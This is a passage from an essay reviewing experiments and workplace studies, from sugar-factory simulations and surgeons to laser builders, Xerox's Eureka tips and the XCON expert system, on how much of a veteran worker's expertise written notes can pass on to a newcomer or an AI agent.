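| Practice only | 1.97 | 2.85 | | |
| 12 correct examples, then practice | 4.63 | 5.33 | 42% | 45% |
| One rule, then practice | 4.00 | 5.91 | 32% | 56% |

The shares would be higher if measured against a real veteran, because few people would play perfectly. They are also averages over all 200 trials, so a reader can't tell from them whether the groups with notes were still ahead at the end.

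It is surprising that the rule did not help more, since it is one sentence long, correct, and sufficient for perfect play. People who had it scored about half of what it allows in the sugar task. Perhaps some of them stopped trusting it when the noise spoiled a correct choice. The sugar task may also have made "halfway" hard to work out, because it measures workers in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons. The rule closed more of the gap in the person task, where both scales use the same words. Whatever the reason, people often failed to act on a note that was correct and complete. A low share in this experiment therefore cannot mean that the notes were incomplete, and it is unlikely to mean that the task contains much that nobody can put into words.

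The rule roughly doubled people's scores, but Berry and Broadbent's lessons on the principles of the same system had no effect on how well people controlled it. The main difference is that the rule specifies what a manager should enter, while the principles describe how the factory behaves. Pirolli and Anderson found a similar contrast when they taught recursion. An accurate note explaining how a system works may be of little use to someone who has to make a decision.

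People also differ a good deal in how completely they can describe what they do. McGeorge and Burton asked people how they had run the system, turned the answers into computer procedures where they could, and had the computer run the system using them. For about a third of the people, the procedure did at least as well as they had, so their descriptions included everything that mattered for control. The other two-thirds had left something out or had never known why they were succeeding.

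Slusarz and Sun tried to explain the 1989 results with a computer model that combines a neural network, which learns gradually from reward, with a list of explicit rules, which the model tests and discards if they fail. To simulate the groups that were given prepared material, they put the 12 examples or the halfway rule on the list before practice began. The network had four times as much weight as the list in each decision, but the prepared entries still raised the model's score in the sugar task from 2.28 to about 4.1. This suggests that a few good rules can help even when most of a decision comes from habit. But the network kept learning throughout, so the simulation doesn't test how the same rules would affect a network that had stopped learning.

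### What people leave out of their instructions

The letter strings from the amnesia study provide another test of written notes. The psychologist Arthur Reber invented the task in the 1960s. People memorise strings generated from rules about which letter can follow which, and are told only afterwards that there were rules. In Reber's first study, they correctly judged whether new strings followed the rules 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but could say little about how they did it. Allen and Reber found that people who had seen the strings for 10 to 15 minutes still did better than chance two years later.

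In another 1989 study, Mathews and colleagues also used partners in this task. Learners judged 800 strings and were told each time whether they were right. Every so often they gave complete instructions, which went to partners who had not studied any strings. The partners did much better than chance, and they improved as the learners' instructions improved, but they always did worse than the learners. The instructions therefore closed a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it.

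In an experiment by Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, participants looked at strings for ten minutes, judged 100 new ones, and then described their rules as fully as they could. Their judgments were right 63% of the time, while a simulation that applied the rules they described was right 53% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, the described rules reproduced (53 − 50) ÷ (63 − 50), or 23%, of the participants' advantage over guessing. A human reader might have done better than the simulation by working out what the participants meant, as an experienced colleague does with a vague note.

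Part of the problem is that people do not know which of their judgments are good. Chan asked people how confident they were in each answer. Among those who had only memorised the strings, confidence was weakly correlated with accuracy (0.20). Those who had looked for rules while studying were no more accurate overall, but their confidence was more closely correlated with accuracy (0.54). In another study, people scored well above chance even when they thought they were guessing. People who mistake their good judgments for guesses are unlikely to include them in a handover note.

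People can reveal much more of what they know when asked a different question. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong as they judged it, instead of asking them for rules. The marks accounted for people's accuracy almost exactly. A manager who wants a senior engineer's knowledge on paper might therefore get more by asking the engineer to mark up twenty old tickets than by asking for a guide, though none of these studies tried that with real work.

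People who only look at examples fail to learn some rules. In one of Mathews and colleagues' experiments, the first half of each string of letters determined the second half. T was matched with X in the corresponding position, P with C, and V with S, so TPPVXCCS was correct. People who only held strings in mind and recognised them a few seconds later learned almost nothing of this rule. People who knew there were rules, tried to find the errors in faulty strings, and then saw the corrected versions did better. Those who did the recognition task first and then looked for errors did best.

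### When advice and observation fail

Berry and Broadbent found in 1988 that telling people to look for the rules can make them perform worse. They used two versions of the simulated person. In the easy version, the person's friendliness depended on what the participant had just done. In the hard version, it depended on what the participant had done one turn earlier, which people are unlikely to notice. Each group had 12 people.

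After 20 trials, the experimenters told some participants to work out how the responses depended on their own behaviour. Over the next 20 trials, this advice improved control of the easy version and worsened control of the hard one. Before the last 20 trials, the experimenters told the same participants which of their actions mattered, and these participants then did better than the uninstructed groups on both versions.

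The same experimenters found that practice helped only with tasks of the same kind. Practice with one simulated person helped people with another, and practice managing one transport system helped them with another. But practice with a person did not help with transport, or the reverse, although all the tasks had the same underlying equation. In the editor study by Singley and Anderson, people kept much of their skill when most of the keys changed, perhaps because they could still see that they were editing text. In the person and transport tasks, people had no way to recognise the similarity. Those who were told how two similar tasks were connected transferred less than those who were told nothing.

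Berry also tested whether people can learn by watching. People who had watched somebody else run the factory or deal with the hard version of the person did no better when their own turn came. In a related experiment, some people made the decisions while the experimenter typed them in, and others typed in the experimenter's decisions. Both groups then did worse on their own than people who had done the whole task from the start. Watching did help with the easy version of the person. A newcomer who sits beside a colleague may therefore learn a lot when each action has a visible effect, but little when the effect comes later and depends on something else.

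### From the sugar factory to the office

A sugar-factory manager has almost no context to learn. There are no customers with odd histories, no unwritten preferences and no past decisions to look up. She lacks only one equation, or a table with 12 rows. A new support engineer lacks hundreds of separate facts, many of which she could use as soon as somebody told her, so notes could easily close a larger share of the gap in support work than in the factory.

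Researchers also chose these tasks because people have trouble explaining them. A task is close to ideal for this purpose if each output depends on the previous one and includes random noise. Some office work is similar, as when a manager tries something with her team and sees the result weeks later, mixed with the effects of everything else. But much office work, such as checking an expense claim against a policy, is closer to the easy version of the person task, where people can say what they have learned and others can learn by watching.

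In another respect, the experiments are too favourable to practice. Participants learned the result of every decision immediately, and the rules never changed. The tasks therefore met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for sound intuition, but office work often meets neither.

The people who gave instructions had made at most 800 decisions. They were beginners who had recently improved, and the 1989 result suggests that they needed time to find words for what they could do. A veteran might instead have lost the words, like the expense clerk who can no longer quote the policy she applies. If both are true, workers may write their best notes somewhere between these two stages, but these experiments were too short to identify when.

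The partners in these experiments also had only the transcript, so they could not ask the writer what an instruction meant or describe a case it did not cover. A new hire who sits next to a colleague can usually do both, so the experiments test written notes more strictly than that kind of job does.

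## Workplace data on which gains move with the worker

A worker with five years in one job has gained both context and skill, and seeing how well she does after moving to another employer might separate the two more reliably than asking her. Suppose a support engineer leaves GitLab for a rival. She can still read a log and judge when to stop investigating, but what she knew about GitLab's customers and ticket stages is now useless. If she does nearly as well in her first month at the rival as in her last at GitLab, most of what she had gained was skill, whereas falling back to a newcomer's level would mean that most of it was context.

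Her replacement provides a second test. He should get any context she wrote down as soon as he reads it, but he has only the skill he brings. If he matches her within days, either he was already skilled or the job needed little skill beyond what he had.

In practice, a worker who moves leaves behind more than context.

| What the worker's results depend on | After she moves to a new employer | When a replacement takes her old job |
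|---|---|---|
| Skill in the trade | She keeps it | He has only what he brings |
| Context that someone wrote down | It loses its use | He gets it on reading |
| Context that nobody wrote down | It loses its use | He has to ask or find out |
| Practice with particular colleagues | She has to start again | He has to start again |
| Equipment, assistants and the firm's name | She loses them | He gets them at once |

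A worker who does worse after a move may have lost context, but she may equally have lost the help of colleagues or an assistant, which no notes could have replaced. People also change jobs after an unusually good year or because things are going badly, and either can distort a comparison of their performance before and after the move.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Workers also keep learning in the time between one job and the next. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, avoided this problem by studying people who work for several organisations at once. They looked at coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Their data cover every such operation in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average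 quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually worked for only one hospital.

The measure of performance was the share of patients who died in hospital, adjusted for how ill they had been beforehand:

adjusted death rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate

One surgeon did 143 operations at one hospital, with an adjusted rate of 0.7%, and 74 at another, with a rate of 3.6%. Huckman and Pisano picked this case because the contrast was stark, and a worse hospital could explain it. They therefore estimated, across all patients, how the odds of death varied with the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital and those elsewhere separately. They held constant the patient's condition and the recent death rates of both the surgeon and the hospital.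 The result was roughly

log-odds of death = constant − 0.0106 × operations here − 0.0003 × operations elsewhere + other factors

Ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, compared with about 0.3% for ten more at other hospitals, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two effects was significant at the 3% level. Recent practice seemed to help mainly at the hospital where the surgeon had done it, which would not be expected if operations added only to a surgeon's general skill.

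Cardiac surgeons train for up to seven years after medical school, and they presumably take that training with them from one hospital to the next. The estimates cover only what a few dozen recent operations add to that training, so they don't show that surgery is mostly a matter of context. They are also imprecise. The 95% range for the effect of operations at other hospitals runs from a benefit almost as large as that of operations at the same hospital to a harm of similar size. Huckman and Pisano calculated that if every surgeon who worked at more than one hospital moved all their patients to their main one, about 12 fewer people would die each year, out of 598.

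A busy surgeon may also get the best staff, because bypass surgery is profitable and a hospital that depends on one surgeon for much of it may let that surgeon choose the anaesthetist. To allow for this, Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of all the hospital's bypass operations as a control. Ten more operations at the same hospital still significantly lowered the odds of death, by about 8%, but the difference between the effects of operations there and elsewhere was now significant only at the 13% level. A surgeon's share and number of operations tend to rise together, so the data cannot separate influence from familiarity very well. Huckman and Pisano describe their evidence for familiarity as preliminary in the published version of the study, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006).

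Familiarity includes both context and skill. A visiting surgeon could learn from one page where the hospital keeps its instruments and how to reach the blood bank at night. But Huckman and Pisano cite research showing that experienced surgical teams can often operate with very little talk, and a team probably can't learn that from a page. They also could not tell whether surgeons and teams had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

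### Star analysts who change banks

Stock analysts who change banks usually leave their colleagues behind, unlike surgeons who divide the week between two hospitals. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in their industry, using scores from the fund managers who read their research.

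Analysts suit the test because little else changes when they switch banks. They cover the same industry for mostly the same clients, and they rarely have to leave New York. The rankings suggest that an analyst's performance depends on the bank, although 85% of the people Groysberg and his colleagues interviewed on Wall Street believed it did not. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

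The decline depended on the kind of move. Groysberg and colleagues compared the six biggest banks, which gave analysts far more resources, with the other 72.

| Move | Share of moves | What happened to the analyst's performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | It fell for two years, then matched that of analysts who had stayed put |
| From one of the six biggest to a smaller bank | About 25% | It fell most |
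| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | It often did not fall |

According to *Can They Take It With Them?*, a research paper on star analysts, those who moved with teammates showed no significant decline either.

Missing context cannot explain all of this. An analyst who joins a bigger bank has at least as many new colleagues and systems to learn as one who joins a smaller bank, yet her results hold up. Much of the lasting loss therefore looks like a loss of resources. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information from a company that an assistant at Merrill would have had in under an hour. The analyst knew what to ask for, so better notes would not have helped.

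Moves between similar banks are better evidence about knowledge, because the resources stay much the same. The analysts' performance recovered after two years, which is consistent with their learning how the new bank works, but two years is a long time to learn things that somebody could have written down. Groysberg and colleagues found that stars were slow to give up habits that had worked before, and that their new colleagues often resented their pay and kept information from them. Some of the delay may therefore come from context that colleagues could have shared but chose not to.

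The rankings may also measure fame more than ability. Emery and Li (2009) found in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* that recognition generally mattered most to an analyst's rank, though performance sometimes had an effect. Gresse and Porteu de la Morandiere (2016) found in *Rising and Senior Stars in European Financial Analyst Rankings* that the size of an analyst's employer matters most to recognition in Europe. An analyst who joins a small bank could therefore drop in the rankings because fewer fund managers hear of her, even if her forecasts stay as good as before.

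Luck could also explain the decline. If banks hire analysts at their peak, the next year will usually be worse wherever they work. But that should affect every kind of move, so it does not explain why analysts who moved with teammates escaped the decline. Perhaps only the strongest analysts can persuade a new employer to hire their whole team.

### What a firm loses when a worker dies

When a worker leaves, the worker may struggle, as the stars did, and the employer has to fill the gap. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2017), economists know much more about the worker's side. Many studies show that people who lose their jobs earn less for years afterwards, which fits the economist Gary Becker's idea that some of what a worker learns is useful only to one firm.

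Ordinary departures are a poor guide to what a firm loses when a worker leaves, because people often leave when the firm is already in trouble. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) instead uses 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. After a death, the remaining workers' wages rose on average, which should not happen if the firm could hire an equally good replacement at the going wage. The remaining workers also became more likely to stay.

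The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who had died. Firms apparently paid more to keep people who could already do the job, which suggests that they could not easily hire someone from outside who would do it as well. In an earlier version of the study, Jäger and Heining also found that wages fell for coworkers in other occupations when the dead worker had been highly skilled or specialised. For example, a technician may be worth less to a firm that has lost the engineer whose designs she built.

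Both results show that workers are costly to replace, but not why. The firm may have lost knowledge of its own machines and customers, or it may need months to find another person in that trade. A hiring delay would be just as costly if the job involved no context at all. Wages cannot show which explanation is right, since the firm would pay to keep its remaining workers in either case.

An unexpected death also leaves no time for a handover, while a worker who is about to retire can spend her last months writing down what she knows. Comparing firms that lose similar workers to death and to retirement would therefore be useful. But a firm that expects a retirement can also start looking for a successor early, which would reduce its losses whether or not anyone read the notes.

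### A car plant where newcomers started ahead

Sometimes a firm can add many new workers without losing what the earlier ones learned. Economists call the gains from producing the same thing repeatedly "learning by doing". A well-known example is the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per worker rose by about 2% a year for 15 years from the mid-1930s with almost no new investment. The usual explanation is that the workers got better at their jobs. But we can't tell from total output whether the workers themselves improved or the way they had arranged the plant did.

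*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) examines this using detailed records from a car assembly plant. The company had just redesigned its cars, installed new machines and changed the layout of the line, so everyone was starting again. Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, reports that defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks of full production. A second shift started around the seventh week, after watching the first shift for a week. Its workers were probably less experienced, because senior workers tended to choose the first shift. Yet they started with a much lower defect rate than the first shift had at the time, and they stayed ahead for the rest of the year.

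The second shift immediately closed more than 100% of the gap between a newcomer (the first shift in its opening week) and an experienced worker (the same shift seven weeks later). Notes contributed to this by prompting changes to the line. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers came round and worked with the team to move tools, regroup operations or change the line in some other way. The second shift inherited a line that already included these solutions, so it did not have to read the whiteboards.

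Three other findings suggest that the improvement was in the assembly line. Defects rose only slightly when experienced workers were absent. The same stations caused trouble on both shifts, although different people worked at them. When the plant began to build a second and then a third version of the car, each new version had a high defect rate at first, even though many of the same people were building it. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers had been important in producing the knowledge but had not retained most of it.

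This is a strong example of replacements benefiting immediately from what others had learned, but there are also strong alternative explanations. Some of the early defects may have been ordinary problems with new machines, which the engineers would have fixed anyway. The week of watching may also have helped. In the laboratory, people learned by watching when each action had a visible effect, and a badly fitted door is easy to see.

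Office work offers fewer chances to build knowledge into the workplace, but there are some. For example, a support engineer can write a script that converts the dates in a file before importing it, so the next person doesn't need a reminder or the habit of doing it by hand. An AI agent that can save code for later sessions can do the same.

### Salespeople who asked for advice

Managers in the car plant had a system for collecting what workers knew, but in many offices, people who could help each other sit a few desks apart and never discuss how they work. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment at a sales firm, where they encouraged some workers to seek advice from a randomly chosen partner in short, structured meetings. These workers' sales rose by more than 15% on average.

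Sandvik and colleagues also tested whether the meetings had only made people try harder, by offering other pairs a reward for increasing their joint sales. These pairs sold more during the experiment but not afterwards, whereas the people who had held meetings kept their gains. Pairs with both the meetings and the reward did little better than pairs with the meetings alone. People gained most when their partner was a high performer. A lasting gain that depends on the partner's ability looks much more like learning than extra effort.

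The best salespeople could evidently put some of what they knew into words. This knowledge had not spread earlier because nobody had asked for it, so it was tacit only in Collins's relational sense. But it was not all context, because a sales technique may work just as well at another firm. For example, an answer that reassures a customer worried about the price is useful to anyone who sells something similar. A salesperson would take that answer with her to a new job, although she could also write it down.

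A written guide might not have raised sales by 15%, because salespeople in a meeting can ask each other questions, which the partners in the laboratory experiments could not. To find out how much of the gain depended on asking questions, the experimenters would have needed another group that received only a transcript of other people's meetings.

### Support staff with an AI assistant

The closest thing to such a guide in the workplace data is an AI assistant that suggested what customer support agents should write while they chatted with customers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 human agents whose employer introduced the assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

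With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled staff became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The first version of the paper reported an average gain of 14%, and a gain of 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that the assistant was passing on the practices of the best staff to everyone else, which would explain why the best staff had so little to gain from it.

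If so, much of what separates a good support worker from a new one can be passed to the new one as text. No expert had to write it down, because models of this kind learn from records of what workers did and can pick up habits that the workers themselves could not have described. The assistant's model had stored what it learned in its weights and produced a suggestion for the particular customer on the line. A newcomer using it only has to decide whether to use the suggestion, rather than find the right page in a handbook and work out whether it applies. Those who followed the suggestions more closely gained more.

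Software faults sometimes made the assistant fail without warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, staff still resolved issues faster than they had before the assistant arrived, which would not be expected if they had used it only to look things up. But they had also been in the job longer by then, so a fair estimate has to subtract what they would have learned in those months anyway. Staff who were still waiting for the assistant can be used to estimate that learning.

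It is less clear what the staff retained. They may have memorised fixes for common faults, which is context, or become better at finding out what a customer needs, which is skill. Staff with the assistant also became more fluent in English, especially those outside the United States, and they can take that fluency to any employer. An agent with frozen weights would have retained none of this unless it had saved something to a file before the outage.

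### Firm-specific skill

Economists call knowledge firm-specific when it is worth more at one employer than at others. Whether knowledge is useful elsewhere is separate from whether anyone can write it down, so firm-specific knowledge isn't necessarily all context that a firm could put in a file. Examples from a support team illustrate the difference.

| | Useful at many employers | Useful mainly at this one |
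|---|---|---|
| Someone could write it down | How an index speeds up a database search | One customer's "server" is really three machines |
| It comes mostly with practice | Knowing when to stop digging and ask for a call | Handling an outage smoothly with four particular colleagues |

Studies of people who change employers can show which gains move with the worker, but they don't separate context from skill, so they don't show how much notes would help. A surgical team that has learned to work almost without speaking has a skill, even though that skill is worth little at another hospital. Even if Huckman and Pisano had found that surgeons' recent gains were entirely specific to one hospital, a perfect set of notes might have given a visiting surgeon only a small part of them. METR's finding that outside contractors took several times longer than maintainers on the same code issues also doesn't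 separate context from skill.

Some of what moves with a worker can be learned without practice. The salespeople could probably have used their techniques at another employer, and one conversation was enough to pass some of them on. Much of what is useful at many employers can also be written down, which is why textbooks exist. A language model has been trained on many textbooks before it starts any job, so this part of a veteran's advantage over a human newcomer may not hold against the model.

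A more direct test would be to give some visiting surgeons a thorough written briefing on the hospital and its staff before they first operate there, and give others none. If the briefing made them as safe as surgeons who operate there every week, the local surgeons' advantage would be context. A smaller improvement could mean that the advantage comes from practice with the team, or just that the people who wrote the briefing left out much of what they knew, as people did in the laboratory.

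## Case histories of writing expertise down

A written briefing for visiting surgeons is still only an idea, but people in other fields have tried to pass on expertise in writing, and observers have recorded some of the results. Physicists tried to build a new laser from published papers, photocopier technicians wrote repair tips for one another, and programmers wrote experts' knowledge as rules for a computer.

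### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

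Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to, and he later visited five in North America. He could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge, because a laser either works or doesn't. Nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. People who had never built the laser could not pass the knowledge on. Collins twice heard of someone failing after learning from a person who had "all the particulars" but did not have a laser.

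The scientists left things out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins later called knowledge kept secret in this way relational tacit knowledge, and the secrecy shows only that these scientists were competing with their readers.

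The authors would have had trouble even if they had been more generous, because they did not know which details mattered. One builder had four theories of how the laser worked, and they contradicted each other. Another noticed only because of his previous experience that a laser at a different laboratory worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. In one case the written information was misleading. A laboratory with a working laser supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one group found impossible. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly. Collins thought cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

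A better text might have been enough. Collins mentions a later article with scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. Collins published his study before the outcome was known.

Even when a paper includes the important details, readers may not recognise them. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows an attempt to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after it is set ringing. This is usually measured by the quality factor, and physicists at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. For about 20 years, nobody elsewhere got above roughly 50 million. A team in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from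 a Russian colleague.

The visiting Russian physicist hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than the Glasgow physicists had used, and greased the thread with lard or by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Russians had already published a book with a diagram of a short thread and a remark that pork fat was important. But a reader could easily take the diagram as a rough sketch, and there was no good way to write down how much grease was enough. The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of similar readings, while their visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days.

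One sentence could have conveyed the length of the thread, but judging the grease by eye is closer to skill. Writing could also convey some of the patience needed. Collins suggests that researchers report how many attempts a measurement took at first and how many it still takes, so that readers know how long to persist. By the end, the knowledge could at least be carried to another laboratory without the Russians, since a member of the Glasgow team repeated the measurement at Stanford in their absence.

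### Repair stories and the Eureka database

Xerox's repair technicians had plenty of written instructions, but the instructions often didn't help. In the late 1970s the company had fewer recruits with military training, so it decided to use less skilled staff and give them manuals that listed the steps without the reasons for them. In these manuals, each test result determined which test to run next or which part to replace.

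Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre PARC, took the company's training course for technicians and then went with them on service calls. He found that they solved the hardest problems by telling each other what they called war stories. Stewart Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* draws on Orr's 1996 book, *Talking About Machines*, and on later papers from PARC.

In one story, Xerox's engineers had improved a circuit board that burned out whenever a part called a dicorotron short-circuited. The new board survived, but the machine crashed and displayed an error code that sent technicians to the wrong components. Occasionally it also displayed a second code, which did lead to the dicorotron. Two technicians spent four hours on the fault before they saw the second code and understood it. The original manual could not have covered this problem, because the engineers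 created it later, when they changed the board.

The lesson of that story would fit in two lines, but technicians also used stories in a way that is harder to replace with a file. Cox (2007), in *Reproducing Knowledge*, quotes Orr's observation that technicians told stories in the middle of a diagnosis, when they had many facts about a machine but no explanation. A colleague would recall a similar case, and they would see whether it explained the facts. The colleague had to know which of many old cases resembled the new one.

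PARC first tried to help the technicians with a diagnostic program. In 1991, technicians who saw it called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults, which everyone already knew how to fix. The researchers then built Eureka, a database of tips written by the technicians, and tried it first in France. A technician who had an idea for a tip worked on it with a local expert. Other technicians and engineers then reviewed it, removed duplicates and consulted specialists in that product if they disagreed. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians in the pilot group feared payment would lead people to write too many poor ones, and asked to have their names on the tips instead.

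Each tip gave a problem, a cause and a solution. One deals with Xerox's own coated paper, which jams when fed from Tray 3. The author tells readers to load it with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and as a last resort to coat the registration transport with antistatic fluid. A trained technician knows where the registration transport is and can act on the tip immediately, but most office workers could not. He also gives his name and employee number in case anyone has questions, which the laser builders' rivals did not do.

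In the French trial, the researchers compared 40 technicians who had Eureka to 40 similar ones without it. After two months, the technicians with Eureka spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on each repair, though the special training and attention may have contributed. Xerox then gave Eureka to all 1,300 French technicians, a fifth of whom submitted tips. In Canada, where the database soon held 1,900 tips for 76 products, maintenance costs fell by 5 to 8%. According to KMWorld's *Best Practices Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, technicians in Brazil were about to replace a $40,000 machine when they found a Canadian tip and repaired the machine with a 90-cent connector.

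These savings measure how much skilled people gain from notes by other skilled people. All the technicians had been trained, and many had years of experience. Nobody compared newcomers with veterans, so the savings don't measure how much of the gap between them the notes closed.

Much of what Orr had observed never reached the database. About half the faults the technicians dealt with came from customers misusing the machines, and a large part of the job was teaching customers without annoying them. Cox points out that Eureka contained only technical fixes, and nothing about customers or the history of a particular machine. Brand suggests this is because all the technicians had the same machines but each team had its own customers. Notes about customers may also not have been worth the effort to write, since a note about one office manager would have only two or three readers.

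Cox also warns that Xerox had reasons to tell this as a success story. It sold Eureka's technology to other companies, and a public relations firm had advised it to use PARC's research to repair its reputation. Cox still accepts that Eureka worked and saved money. But Eureka did not replace conversation, and technicians kept using the two-way radios that an earlier project had given them. When Orr asked whether typed messages would work as well, they told him that typing could not convey the stress in a colleague's voice.

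### Expert systems

The diagnostic program that the technicians rejected was an expert system, a program that applies IF–THEN rules based on what experts know. Programmers called knowledge engineers interviewed the experts and wrote the rules. These systems were a harder test of written expertise than Eureka was, because a machine had no common sense or experience with which to fill in anything the engineers left out.

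In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the rates for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. On these ten cases, at least, a few hundred written rules could match experts at a narrow task that requires judgment. Even so, hospitals never used MYCIN routinely.

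Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck in building them. The part of the program that applied the rules was fairly simple, and engineers could reuse it in other fields. But they had to get the rules from busy specialists a few at a time, while learning enough of the subject to understand the answers. Specialists often could not state a rule until they saw the program get a case wrong.

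Engineers working on another system, XCON, found a way around this. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let its customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. Somebody had to check that the roughly 90 components in an order would work together, add any that were missing, and decide where each one went. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes building a program to do this at Carnegie Mellon University, where it was called R1. A DEC engineer explained the job to him and gave him two manuals. He used these to write about 250 rules in three months, enough to handle simple orders.

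For the harder ones, McDermott ran the program on orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. When an expert objected, the two of them worked out when the program's choice was wrong and what it should do instead. The mistake usually reminded the expert of related problems, so one conversation could produce several new rules. McDermott had guessed that the first version contained about half the knowledge it needed, but five months later the program had grown from 250 rules for the basic job to 750, and the 500 new ones handled exceptions.

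This fits the laboratory finding that people reveal more of what they know when they mark particular cases than when they describe their rules. If experts had written a guide to configuring computers, they might well have produced something like the first 250 rules and thought it complete.

In late 1979, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of these concerned details that human staff did not normally work out. DEC began to use the program regularly in January 1980. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and that it saved an estimated $25 million a year.

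XCON therefore closed nearly the whole gap without any skill in the reader. The task made this easier than it would be in most jobs. McDermott found that with enough knowledge, the program could choose the right component at every step and never had to undo a choice. Most of what an expert configurer knew was apparently facts about parts and how they fit together. A support engineer usually has to backtrack when working through a fault.

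DEC kept changing its products, so the rules were never finished. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* reports that a group of DEC engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the program themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train more people for it, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. XCON's knowledge was all in writing, but people still needed months of practice to learn how to revise it.

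According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make changes easier. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent the most serious drawback of the approach. Many builders of expert systems had not planned for this effort because they expected a thorough analysis at the start to capture everything the system needed (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). In a business like DEC's, builders faced Feigenbaum's bottleneck again with every new product.

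### Why some attempts worked

A skilled reader helps, but in these cases skill was neither sufficient nor always necessary. The physicists who failed to build the laser were professionals, and XCON worked with no skill of its own. A writer can make up for a reader's lack of skill by writing more, as McDermott did when he added 500 rules for exceptions that an experienced person might have handled without being told. Technicians writing tips for Eureka could stop after a few lines because their readers were trained. The AI agents that load skill files today fall somewhere between a trained technician and XCON in skill.

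Checking made a clearer difference. People who knew the job reviewed every Eureka tip, and experts corrected XCON's rules by looking at what the program did with orders. The laser researchers had no reason to watch a stranger follow their published instructions. If they had done so, they might have learned about the banister rail much sooner. The sapphire measurement suggests the same, because both sides discovered what the published account lacked only when they worked together in person.

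A text that was once good enough goes out of date when the work changes, as the copier manual did when Xerox introduced the new circuit board. Eureka and XCON remained useful through constant change because people kept adding to them. DEC paid specialists to update XCON, while Xerox's technicians wrote and reviewed Eureka tips on top of their normal work. The laser builders had a different problem, because their machine changed little but their understanding of it was still developing. The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show how much each factor contributed.

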